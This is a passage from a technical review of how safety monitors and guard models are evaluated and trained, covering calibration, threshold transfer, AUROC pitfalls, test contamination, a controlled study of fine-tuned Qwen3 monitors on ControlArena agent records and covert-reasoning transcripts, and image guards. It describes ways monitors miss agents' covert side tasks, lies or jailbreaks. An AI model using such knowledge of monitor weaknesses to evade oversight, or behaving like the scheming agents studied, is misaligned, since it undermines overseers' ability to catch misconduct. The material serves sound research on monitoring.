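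The opposite check is to reword a policy without changing its meaning, which should leave every verdict the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini was the most consistent of four models under one policy and the least consistent under another. Developers should therefore run this check on the policy they intend to deploy. They should also rerun some items with nothing changed, since a model may change a few verdicts at random.

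### Calibration and threshold transfer

A monitor is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts verdicts into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of verdicts in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of verdicts, and acc(*b*) and conf(*b*) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a monitor's verdicts fall into two bins. In the first, 51 of 60 verdicts (85%) are right, and the average confidence is 95%. In the second, 28 of 40 (70%) are right, and the average confidence is 70%. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard they tested had an error above 30 points on at least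 one unfamiliar kind of input.

A low calibration error doesn't make a monitor useful. If half of the test items are harmful, a monitor that gives every item a 50% chance of being harmful has a calibration error of zero but can't tell harmful from harmless. An accurate monitor can also be badly calibrated, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. The paper also measures the share of all items that a monitor gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. These are the errors an operator is least likely to send to a human reviewer.

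Operators also have to choose a threshold for the monitor's scores. To aim for a false positive rate of 5%, a developer can score a set of harmless texts and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. Threshold transfer means that the false positive rate stays close to 5% on harmless texts from other sources.

A cut-off chosen on one set of texts often gives a different false positive rate on another. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that use a chat model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set each detector's cut-off to give 5% false positives on 200 curated instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. The false positive rate of one detector, MTK, rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. Because 200 texts is a small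 sample, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but not these.

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a cut-off flagged none of 192 harmless replies. After the request templates and source formats changed, the same cut-off flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a worst-case false positive rate of 79% against a target of 5%, although some configurations met the target.

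A misplaced cut-off is easier to fix than lost understanding. In the vision-language study, resetting the cut-off on harmless examples from the new setting brought every configuration within the study's criterion. But the reset can also show that the monitor is weaker. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the cut-offs on real prompts, the share of attacks detected by a linear probe on Llama 2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. A developer therefore needs to measure the false positive rate with the old cut-off and the detection rate with a new one, for both the guard and its base model. None of these three studies compared a guard with its base model in this way, so they don't establish whether fine-tuning makes transfer worse.

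### Why AUROC can hide a failure

AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss every harmful message at a low false positive rate. Suppose 6% of harmless messages score higher than every harmful message, and the other 94% score lower than every harmful message. A random harmful message then outscores a random harmless one 94% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.94. At any false positive rate below 6%, the cut-off is above all the harmful messages and the monitor catches none of them.

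Tehabsim and colleagues found a real case much like this. Against an attack that adds a specially chosen suffix to a harmful request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama 2. It caught 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Its average AUROC across twelve kinds of attack on Llama 3 was 0.962, but it caught only 17.4% of attacks at a target false positive rate of 1%.

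Accuracy can hide the same failure. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to reason in writing before giving a safety verdict. It was right 80.6% of the time and caught 76.9% of harmful items, but it also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. With the cut-off raised to allow only 1% false positives, it caught 13.8% of harmful items, compared with 40.0% when reasoning was switched off. Reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, so the model was nearly as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts. A reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) had 99.8% of its scores at one extreme or the other, which left almost no room to adjust the cut-off.

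A base model often reasons before answering, while the guard fine-tuned from it often doesn't. If a developer measures the guard's loss by comparing the two this way at a 1% false positive rate, the guard may look better only because it doesn't reason. Both models should run with reasoning or both without it, and the results should include the detection rate at the false positive rate the service can tolerate.

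### What can distort the comparison

If test items leak into a guard's training data, the guard's scores will be too high. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a small detector, scored an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 examples it had not seen. The second test may also have contained a different kind of attack, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

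If the base model was trained on test problems, fine-tuning can appear to damage a skill when it has only made the model forget memorised answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found, in small models tested on mathematics, that supervised fine-tuning can lower a test score by overwriting memorised problems.

Developers can look for leaks by searching for long word sequences that appear in both the training and test sets, as *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) did. *StepGuard* (2026) also compared meanings, then retrained the guard without the training examples whose software tools were most like those in the tests, and found no systematic drop in performance. Such checks can still miss what *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls distributional contamination, where a new test item follows a template used in training.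 Guards trained on synthetic data seem especially prone to this, because one generator may write both the training and the test items.

A difference in the share of harmful prompts can create an accuracy gap between two test sets by itself. In Young's study, 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8% of harmful prompts overall and passed 97.3% of harmless ones. If it had those rates on both sets, its accuracy would be 0.62 × 21.8 + 0.38 × 97.3 ≈ 51% on the public prompts and 0.93 × 21.8 + 0.07 × 97.3 ≈ 27% on the new ones. So the mix alone could account for about 24 points of its 26-point drop. By the same calculation, the mix could account for only about 3 points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop. Reporting the true and false positive rates separately avoids the problem.

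Labels are another source of error. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a monitor can tell if a record of actions breaks a policy. They found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. Because of these conflicts, any monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same input will make at least 61 errors on the 11,545 items in one version of the test set. That is about 0.5%, but it counts only exact duplicates.

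Different definitions of harm probably matter more. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes changing labels in several public test sets because they didn't fit the policy the study was applying. A guard trained on one data set learns that set's definition of harm, so it may do worse than its base model on a set with another definition, even if it understands the text just as well.

A scoring program can also count a formatting problem as a wrong answer. Xiao and Cai found that the scorer for one set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected a correct answer. Fixing the scorer raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. In Young's trials of different prompt templates, between 13% and 21% of the answers from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard couldn't be read as verdicts. Such answers are failures in deployment, but they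 aren't evidence of lost knowledge, so evaluations should count them separately.

Small samples can make a loss appear or disappear. For a score *p* measured on *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At *p* = 0.5, this is about 2.6 points for 1,445 items and 8 points for 145. Suppose the base model and guard A from the example each judged 500 unfamiliar items. If a developer treats their scores as independent, the difference between 74% and 70% has a margin of about 5.6 points, so the loss could be chance. But both models judged the same items, which makes a sharper comparison possible. If only the base model was right on *b* items and only the guard on *c*, the margin for the difference is

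± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 40 and *c* = 20, this is 3.0 points, so a loss of 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) both cover this kind of paired comparison.

These formulas give margins that are too small when items share an input. If a model tended to get every question about an image right or every one wrong, Song and colleagues' 2,000 items would give little more information than 265 independent items, and the margin at *p* = 0.5 would grow from 2.2 points to 6. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, treats related items as clusters.

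Training adds randomness too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a small chat model on the same data with different random seeds, then measured how often they fulfilled harmful requests. After four passes through the data, the rate ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. An evaluator who trains only one copy can't separate the effect of the training method from chance.

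### A protocol for before and after training

1. Write down the policy, the false positive rate the service can tolerate and the smallest loss that would matter.
2. Collect a familiar test set, several unfamiliar ones, a set of policy pairs and a general exam that includes rare languages. If the target false positive rate is 1%, include about 1,500 harmless texts in each monitoring set, which gives a margin of about half a point.
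3. Check the sets for leaks and ask people to review a sample of the labels.
4. Choose the base model's prompt on separate items, then run the base model on every test and save each verdict and score.
5. Train at least three copies of the guard with different random seeds.
6. Run each copy on the same items, in the same reasoning mode as the base model, and count unreadable answers separately.
7. Set cut-offs for the base model and the guards on familiar harmless texts that are not in the test sets, and apply them unchanged to the unfamiliar sets. Then reset the cut-offs on separate harmless texts from each unfamiliar setting and measure detection again.
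8. Calculate the change on each test with its paired margin of error, followed by the excess gap, the score on policy pairs and the calibration error.
9. If a guard did worse than its base model, try a reworded prompt and a short round of retraining on other examples to find out whether the ability is erased or only unreachable.

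## A controlled experiment on training text monitors

Martin and Roger ran the most direct before-and-after test of a text monitor. They trained general models to flag harm, then compared the trained and untrained versions on the same tests. Most of the differences were gains. A model trained on one kind of harm got better at spotting another, and its scores on general exams did not change. But it also got some easy questions wrong that the untrained model had answered correctly.

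### The design

Martin and Roger used three Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 8, 32 and 235 billion weights. These models can answer at once or reason in writing first. For most of the training, the researchers had them read a policy and a transcript and answer at once with "1" or "0". The monitor's score comes from comparing the probabilities of the two digits, as Shieldstral's does with "yes" and "no".

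They trained with LoRA at rank 32, adding matrices throughout the network, and computed the loss only on the answer token. However long the transcript, the model learns only from whether it produced the right digit and gets no practice writing text. A run on 42,000 examples therefore computes the loss on 42,000 tokens, and one pass takes about 656 steps at 64 examples per step.

The five datasets differ in how closely they resemble one another:

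| Dataset | Items | Text | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | Synthetic chats | Does the user want help with a cyberattack or similar harm? |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | Synthetic chats | Does the user want help with chemical weapons? |
| ControlArena | 4,000 | Records of AI agents doing coding tasks | Did the agent do something dangerous that nobody asked for? |
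| IMDB | 25,000 | Film reviews | Is the review positive? |
| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 | A model's written reasoning about a biology question | Is the model secretly working on a maths problem too? |

ControlArena is the main test. Its records come from four simulated environments. Martin and Roger trained on two and tested on the other two, so even a model trained "directly" on this task is tested on records from new environments. They deliberately included the film reviews as an unrelated task. If training on reviews helped as much as training on cyber harm, the benefit would probably have little to do with harm.

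A language model wrote the cyber chats from a written policy, with instructions to avoid grey areas. A stronger model then graded the chats, and the researchers filtered out the bad ones, leaving 46,623 of 53,333. The resulting data is clean but narrow. The harmful examples are requests for cyber harm, and the harmless ones are legitimate requests about security, such as questions about defending a network.

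### How much carried over to agent records

Training on cyber harm alone gave Qwen3 much of the benefit of training on agent records. If *A* is the AUROC on the ControlArena test, then

share recovered = (*A*<sub>cyber</sub> − *A*<sub>untrained</sub>) / (*A*<sub>direct</sub> − *A*<sub>untrained</sub>) = 0.75

Here *A*<sub>cyber</sub> is the score after training on cyber chats and *A*<sub>direct</sub> is the score after training on ControlArena's own records. In the cyber training, the model read short chats and judged what a user wanted, whereas in the test it read long records of tool use and judged what an AI had done. The result is reassuring, because the very low scores of some released guards on ATBench might suggest that training on chats ruins a monitor for agents.

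The 75% doesn't prove that the model got better at applying a new policy, though. Training may have taught it to flag anything bad, whatever the prompt asked. That would also work well on ControlArena, where the right answer is "1" whenever an agent misbehaves. But this can't be the whole explanation, since chemical harm is just as bad as cyber harm and training on it helped less. The model probably also learned something about computers, which are the subject of both the cyber chats and the agent records.

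The model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well on Covert Reasoning, which Martin and Roger attribute partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that dataset. Calibration alone can't explain a higher AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how a monitor ranks items. Training on reviews must also have improved the ranking, perhaps by giving the model practice at turning a judgement into a single digit. Some of the gain from any classification training may come from this practice.

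Developers rarely have many labelled examples of agents misbehaving, so Martin and Roger also tried keeping the ControlArena training data fixed and mixing in increasing numbers of cyber chats. Each dataset had its own prompt. Performance on both ControlArena and Covert Reasoning was still rising when the cyber chats outnumbered the agent records 14 to 1. Even at that ratio, the model didn't become a plain cyber classifier, likely because the mixture contained two questions and the prompt was still useful.

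The gains didn't depend on the exact wording either. When Martin and Roger paraphrased the policy, or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0", performance stayed the same. On individual items, the trained model's answers agreed across the two formats more often than the untrained model's. So the model had learned more than a link between one fixed prompt and one pair of symbols.

Other researchers have found less transfer. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 650,000 examples from 36 English collections of hate speech and related material, using QLoRA, which is LoRA applied to a compressed copy of the model. For each of nine test collections, they also trained a version without that collection's examples, which gives a figure that can be compared with the 75%.

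Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on lie detection. They got open models to lie in 12 settings, fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied, and held back half the types of lie for testing.

| | Untrained | Trained on other data | Trained on the target | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent records (Martin and Roger) | | | | 75% |
| Hate speech, average of 17 tasks (Edman and colleagues) | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 | 30% |
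| Lies (Anthropic) | 0.60 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.95 | 29% to 43% |

The hate speech scores are mostly F1, and the lie scores are AUROC. The last share is a rough estimate because it assumes the untrained models did equally badly on every type of lie. In the lie experiment, larger prompted models often beat the fine-tuned detectors.

The averages in the hate speech study hide large differences between tasks. When judging whether a tweet was misogynistic, the model recovered 88% of the gain without training on that collection of tweets. The remaining training data had plenty of similar yes/no questions. On follow-up questions about the same tweets, where part of the task had no counterpart in the other data, it recovered 2%. Transfer therefore seems to depend on whether the training data contains a similar question, and Martin and Roger's main test may have been a favourable case.

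On 6 of the 17 tasks, the model did worse than the untrained one. Three of these tasks involve deciding whether a post targets someone. In two of the collections, at least 85% of the posts in this task were targeted, compared with only 51% in the third, so a model could learn from the other collections to expect the wrong share of targeted posts. On one of the three, the score fell from 63.4 to 44.0. Part of such a drop may come from a misplaced cut-off, which lowers F1 but doesn't affect AUROC. Martin and Roger rely on AUROC, so their transfer could look smoother than an operator would find it.

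### Better reasoning and summaries

After one-token training on cyber harm, Qwen3-8B also became a better classifier when it reasoned in writing before answering. Its AUROC in that mode rose from 0.84 to 0.94, meaning that the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the harmless case scored higher fell from 16% to 6%. The training included no written reasoning, so it would have been reasonable to expect this ability to stay the same or get worse.

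To find out where the improvement came from, Martin and Roger had the models reason about each transcript eight times. The untrained model noticed an agent's side task in only some attempts, while the trained model noticed it in nearly all of them and was more likely to give a high score when it did. Scores for harmless transcripts went up slightly but stayed well below the cut-off of 50.

RL trains the reasoning mode directly, but with reasoning, the RL model performed only about as well as the one-token model. Martin and Roger didn't tune the RL thoroughly, so the tie may be due more to their setup than to RL. They had the model make eight attempts at each item and skipped items where all eight got the same reward, since these carry no training signal. The strongest model came from one-token training followed by RL.

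They then replaced the true labels with Qwen3's own. The model labelled the training data in its reasoning mode, then trained on those labels in one-token form. After five rounds, it performed almost as well as a model trained on the true labels. Because a model's own labels can't give it new information about the world, most of the benefit probably came from getting Qwen3 to apply more reliably what it already understood. That would also explain why so few training tokens had such broad effects.

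Summaries improved as well. Some monitoring systems have one model summarise a long record and another judge the summary, so a dangerous action that the summary leaves out goes unnoticed. Models trained on agent records mentioned side tasks more often and were more likely to describe them as suspicious. The model trained on cyber harm mentioned them no more often than before, but was more likely to call them suspicious when it did. This second result is harder to interpret because every transcript in the test contained a side task. The model may have become better at recognising misconduct, or more suspicious of everything.

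### Why the general exams stayed flat

After training on 42,000 cyber examples, Qwen3-8B's scores on the two general exams rose slightly, by 0.2 points on IFEval and 0.1 on MMLU-Pro. The margins of error are small enough to make a broad loss of more than about one point unlikely. This is an unusually good result for fine-tuning. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) compared several ways of protecting a model's general ability during training on a specialised domain, including a new one that gives less weight to hard tokens, and none prevented the loss completely. One difference is that one-token training doesn't change how the model writes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does because it trains on every token of every answer. Researchers have measured much larger general losses in an image guard, so these scores aren't necessarily typical of other monitors.

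*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) describes IFEval as a test of requirements that a program can verify, such as the length of an answer, its format or the use of a keyword. This is much narrower than the ability to follow new policies, which a monitor needs. For example, a monitor asked for "1" or "0" can meet the format and still answer the wrong question.

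English exams can also miss a loss in other languages. Edman and colleagues trained their hate speech model only on English, then tested it on other languages with English prompts. After the full training, it classified text worse overall than the untrained model did, with the largest drops in Arabic and Hindi. It still recognised harmless text almost perfectly in every language, so its errors were mainly hateful posts it let through. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each collection classified text roughly as well as the untrained model. Martin and Roger didn't test for this kind of loss, and their largest training sets were far smaller than the full hate speech collection.

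### Overflowing

Martin and Roger call a monitor "overflowing" when it applies a narrow rule more widely than its prompt says. They trained a model on cyber chats with a prompt about cyber harm. When they used the same prompt with requests for chemical weapons and misinformation, the model began to flag those too. These requests are harmful, but the correct answer is "no" because the prompt asks only about cyber harm.

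This could happen because the training data contained harmful cyber requests and harmless security requests, but no examples of other harms with the answer "0". The rules "flag cyber harm" and "flag harm" therefore give the same answer on every training example, and training can't favour the narrower rule unless the model takes it from the prompt. This is shortcut learning, except that the correct rule was written in every prompt.

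The wording of the policy may have contributed. Under the cyber policy in the paper's appendix, the monitor should block requests "seeking to harm systems or people", and the listed examples include stalking and harassment. If Martin and Roger used this wording in the overflowing test, the model had some basis in the policy for flagging chemical weapons. But they measured the change from the untrained model, and a loose policy alone wouldn't make the trained model read it more broadly than the untrained one did.

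A company that blocks all harmful requests may hardly notice overflowing. It matters more when a flag triggers a specific response, such as sending a case to a cybersecurity team, or when an operator combines several narrow monitors and needs to know which rule a user broke. Overflowing also makes a policy harder to loosen, because the monitor may keep flagging content that the new policy allows.

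### Sticking

The more serious failure is what Martin and Roger call sticking. When they asked whether the user was French, the model kept judging familiar requests by the rule from its training.

They measured both failures with the model's log-odds, the natural logarithm of *P*(yes)/*P*(no). A value of 0 means the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, 3 means it gives "yes" a probability of about 95%, and −3 means about 5%. This measure shows how much training has shifted these probabilities, even on items where the verdict stays the same.

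As with overflowing, the training data did not reward the model for doing better. Each cyber chat came with the same question, so a model could ignore the question without making more errors. This fits the theory that fine-tuning makes an ability unreachable but does not erase it.

The theory also fits the 75% transfer to agent records. Those records look so unlike the cyber chats that they didn't set off the old task. The four combinations of text and question came out like this:

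| | Question from training | New question |
|---|---|---|
| **Chats like those in training** | Better, even with the question reworded | Sticks to the old question |
| **Other text** | Overflows to other harms | Better on agent records |

A monitor can therefore handle new questions about new text but fail on new questions about familiar text. A developer who tests only on new text would miss sticking.

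Two other studies suggest that sticking also happens in models that aren't monitors. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on two decision tasks: General Points and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. When the instructions changed, models trained with one fixed template kept applying what the instructions had meant in training. Varying the prompts during training fixed the problem. For a monitor, this would mean pairing the same chats with several questions that have different answers, so that the answer can't be predicted from the chat alone. Martin and Roger didn't try this on their French example.

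Farajidizaji and Raina found much the same behaviour in small models with no monitor training. They gave Qwen3.5 models a question with four options and asked for the correct one, then gave them the same question and asked for an incorrect one. Their failure rate counts only questions that the model could answer in the first place:

failure rate = *P*(correct option when asked for an incorrect one | correct option when asked for the correct one)

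On reading questions for middle-school students, the rate was 95.72% for the model with 0.8 billion weights and 4.15% for the one with 27 billion. But on one set of arithmetic problems, where the new instruction was to double the answer, the 27-billion model failed more often than the 9-billion one. A monitor built on a very small model may therefore stick to a familiar task even before anyone fine-tunes it, so a developer should measure this rate in the base model too. A developer can calculate the same rate for a monitor by taking harmful chats that it flags under its usual policy, asking a question to which the right answer is "no", and counting how often it still replies "yes".

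### Adding general instruction data

As a remedy, Martin and Roger also trained the model on ordinary instructions. They took 200,000 prompts from Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a public instruction dataset. Various GPT models had written the dataset's answers, so Martin and Roger replaced them with new ones written by Qwen3. Otherwise the model would have had to learn another model's style at the same time.

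Simply shuffling the two kinds of data together worked badly, and the reason is arithmetic. Training programs usually average the error over all the trained tokens in a batch. A classification example has one trained token, and an instruction example had about 4,000. With 3,000 classification examples from ControlArena, the totals were

3,000 classification tokens against 200,000 × 4,000 = 800,000,000 instruction tokens

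So although classification made up 1.5% of the examples, it provided only about one part in 267,000 of the training signal. In a batch with one classification example and 63 instruction examples, the classification example's single digit counts for about one part in 252,000, so the model hardly learns to classify.

Finishing all the classification training before starting the instruction training worked better. No batch then contained both kinds of token, so the long answers couldn't outweigh the digits. On ControlArena, models of all three sizes performed about as well after both stages as after classification training alone. When the researchers shuffled the data, multiplying the error on classification tokens by 125 also helped.

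It isn't obvious why 800 million tokens of further training didn't wipe out what the model had learned from 3,000. Part of the answer may be that Qwen3 wrote the instruction answers itself. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the starting model and *p*<sub>θ</sub> the model in training, the average error on answers sampled from *p*<sub>0</sub> is

−E[log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*)] = *H*(*p*<sub>0</sub>) + KL(*p*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>θ</sub>)

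*H*(*p*<sub>0</sub>) is the randomness of the starting model's answers, which training can't change. The KL term measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's, and it is zero when the two agree. So the second stage mostly moves the model back towards its original answers to ordinary prompts. It affects how the model judges agent records much less, because few ordinary prompts look like them. Training on answers written by a different model would move it towards that model's answers instead, and it might keep less of the classification gains.

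After this second stage, both overflowing and sticking largely disappeared. A model that had called harmful users French could again mostly answer the question. This is further evidence that the first stage hadn't erased the ability.

Adding instruction data slightly lowered accuracy on the task the monitor was trained for. On the 8-billion-parameter model, classification got worse as the amount of instruction data grew, and training on classification first reduced this loss but didn't remove it. The 235-billion-parameter model kept much more of its gains, but Martin and Roger couldn't afford repeated runs at that size. The remedy also takes more computing power, since someone has to generate the 800 million tokens and then train on them. A company that is already training a general model needs little extra computing, because it can put the classification data before an instruction stage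 that it would run anyway. A team that only wants a cheap monitor has to decide whether it will ever need to change the question the monitor answers.

### Limits of the experiment

Nearly all the results come from Qwen3. Martin and Roger also ran a preliminary check on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which normally reasons before it answers. When forced to answer immediately, it scored near or below chance before training and improved a lot with training. When allowed to reason, it improved only a little. The post *training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* adds evidence that trained monitors can work on unfamiliar agent records. Across six such datasets, a monitor trained from Qwen3.5-27B did better than several smaller prompted models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, though the strongest prompted models beat it but cost more to run. Because this monitor is also a Qwen model, the result doesn't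 show whether sticking and overflowing are equally common in other model families.

The range of tasks is narrow too. The evidence for sticking comes from an unrelated question about nationality, but an operator is more likely to make a subtle change, such as allowing penetration testing that the old policy forbade. That might cause more sticking, because the old and new questions are similar, or less, because the model has practised the relevant distinctions. The clear-cut synthetic chats may also make it unusually easy for a model to recognise the old task from the text alone. Real traffic is messier, and a model trained on it might have to pay more attention to the policy.

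Martin and Roger used LoRA throughout. Training all the weights might damage general knowledge more, and their exam results can't rule that out. They found that performance depended heavily on the learning rate and that the best rate differed between data mixes. They chose the rate that gave the best ControlArena test score when they trained directly on ControlArena. That choice makes the direct result look somewhat better than it would on fresh data, and it may put the cyber-trained model at a disadvantage, so the true share recovered could be higher than 75%. The learning rate could matter even more for the failures, since other experiments on language models have linked higher rates to more forgetting. A developer who raises the rate to gain a little accuracy should therefore repeat the French test as well as the exams.

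## Image guards and small encoders before and after safety training

Martin and Roger's text monitors kept their scores on general exams, but an image guard of about the same size scored more than a third lower than its base model on general tests of visual understanding. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared QwenGuard-7B, which judges whether an image breaks a policy, with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general Alibaba model that takes images and text. On QwenGuard's own benchmark, the guard scored 84.57 and the base model 57.08. Across four general tests of visual understanding, the guard averaged 35.98 and the base model 56.92.

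Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the right model for this comparison because QwenGuard is a fine-tuned version of it. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,571 examples, each with an image and a written policy covering nine kinds of harm. The target answer is a short JSON report with a rating ("Safe" or "Unsafe"), a category and a written rationale.

To teach the guard to follow a changed policy, Helff and colleagues took images that broke a rule, edited the policy to allow that kind of content, and changed the rating to "Safe". The benchmark score combines accuracy on these exceptions, *E*, with balanced accuracy, *A*, which is the average of the accuracy on harmful images and the accuracy on harmless ones:

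score = 2*EA* / (*E* + *A*)

In Helff and colleagues' own tests, QwenGuard had an *A* of 89.71 and a score of 84.57, while its base model had an *A* of 67.58 and a score of 63.56. Solving for *E* gives 80% for the guard and 60% for the base. A high *E* is weak evidence that a guard can apply a policy it hasn't seen, so this difference may not mean that fine-tuning made the model better at following a change of policy. The right answer to every exception is "Safe", so a monitor that never flags anything has an *E* of 100%, an *A* of 50% and a score of 66.7, which is higher than the base model's.

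### Lost knowledge or a fixed format

Piao and colleagues also trained their own guard, SafeGuard-VL-RL, from the same base model and data, using RL. The general scores of all three models were:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | QwenGuard-7B | SafeGuard-VL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university subjects) | 45.00 | 36.00 | 45.33 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 68.50 | 57.00 | 68.37 |
| BLINK (basic visual perception) | 54.66 | 12.05 | 53.60 |
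| MMT-Bench (a wide mix of tasks) | 59.55 | 38.89 | 60.76 |
| Average | 56.92 | 35.98 | 57.02 |

QwenGuard's BLINK score is too low for lost knowledge to be the whole explanation. BLINK questions have at most four options, so random guessing would score at least 25%, about twice what the guard managed. The likely reason is that many of its answers weren't answers at all. If the scorer can read a share *r* of the answers, and a share *a* of those are right, then

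*ra* = 0.1205

If the guard had lost no ability, its accuracy on usable answers (*a*) would be 0.547 and the share of its answers that were usable (*r*) would be 0.22. If it was guessing among four options, *a* would be 0.25 and *r* would be 0.48. On either assumption, more than half of its answers were unusable.

BLINK accounts for about half of the drop in the average. On the other three tests, the guard kept between 65% and 83% of its base model's score. Unreadable answers could explain those losses too, but so could wrong ones. Piao and colleagues don't report how many answers were unreadable and how many were wrong.

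One of their examples suggests that both problems occur. It is a multiple-choice question about how many incoming cars there are in a street photograph, with 0, 1 and 2 as the options and instructions to give only the letter of the correct one. The right answer is B, for one car. QwenGuard instead wrote a safety report, with a rationale stating that there was no indication of any incoming cars. The question clearly affected the report, but the implied answer was wrong as well as badly formatted. The base model might have missed the car too, so this one example can't establish that fine-tuning damaged the guard's perception.

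This looks like a broader form of the sticking that Martin and Roger found, since it affected a question about an ordinary street scene.

To tell whether the guard has lost knowledge or only the ability to answer in the required format, a developer could compare the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B and C instead of letting it write freely. If its accuracy recovered, the guard had kept the knowledge. A short round of retraining on unrelated multiple-choice questions would be another test. Even a pure format failure would matter to an operator who wanted to ask the guard a follow-up question, but it would be much easier to repair than lost knowledge.

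### Five policies for the same images

QwenGuard also did worse than its base model at judging harm under new policies. To test this, Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench from harmful images in Helff and colleagues' test set. They used Google's image editor, Nano Banana, to make a safe copy of each image by changing only the harmful part, such as by turning a weapon into a camera. Both images in a pair show the same scene, so a model can't tell them apart by their general look.

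Human annotators labelled the 62 pairs under five policies that Google's Gemini had written. L1 is so permissive that every image counts as safe under it. L5 forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it. Piao and colleagues score each policy by F1 except L1, where they use accuracy because F1 is meaningless when there is nothing to flag. The base model scored 48.68 overall, SafeGuard-VL-RL 45.59 and QwenGuard 32.76.

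The untrained model beat both guards, although its lead over SafeGuard-VL-RL is small for a test with so few images. Each policy has about 120 images, so an accuracy near 50% on one policy has a margin of error of about 9 points. The overall scores don't match the plain averages of the five policies (49.3, 46.9 and 36.1), but the order is the same either way.

The images come from the same collection as QwenGuard's training data, so it is mainly the policy that is new. Under L1, QwenGuard rated only 16% of the images safe, compared with 47% for its base model. But the base model wasn't good at following policies either. Under L5 it scored 70.34, less than the roughly 74 that a monitor would get by flagging every image.

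Answer format seems to have been the problem here too, at least for the smaller guard. QwenGuard-3B scored 0 under both L1 and L5, so it must never have correctly answered "safe" under L1 or "unsafe" under L5. A guard that always gave the same verdict would have done well on one of the two. Most likely, the scorer couldn't read most of QwenGuard-3B's answers as verdicts. The guard scored 84.74 on Helff and colleagues' benchmark, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter version, so that benchmark didn't reveal the problem.

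### Training on one policy at a time

Piao and colleagues then trained the base model on a single policy and tested it on all five. The last column is a plain average:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 49.3 |
| SFT on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| RL on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 48.5 |
| SFT on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 | 50.1 |
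| RL on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 | 50.0 |
| SFT on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 | 51.6 |
| RL on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 48.6 |

SFT on L1 produced a model that always answers "safe", because under L1 the correct answer is always "safe". SFT reduces the average of −ln *p*(correct answer), so a model that gives "safe" a probability of 0.999 for every input has a loss of only 0.001. Ignoring the image and the policy doesn't increase its loss on any training example.

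Under L5, ignoring the input is costly. The best a constant answer can do is to give "unsafe" a probability of 0.59, which leaves an average error of

−0.59 ln 0.59 − 0.41 ln 0.41 ≈ 0.68

The model has to use the image to do better. It could still ignore the policy, since L5 is the only one it sees in training, but it can't give the same answer every time. No developer would train a guard on labels that are all the same, so the L1 result is an extreme case and we can infer little from it about ordinary SFT.

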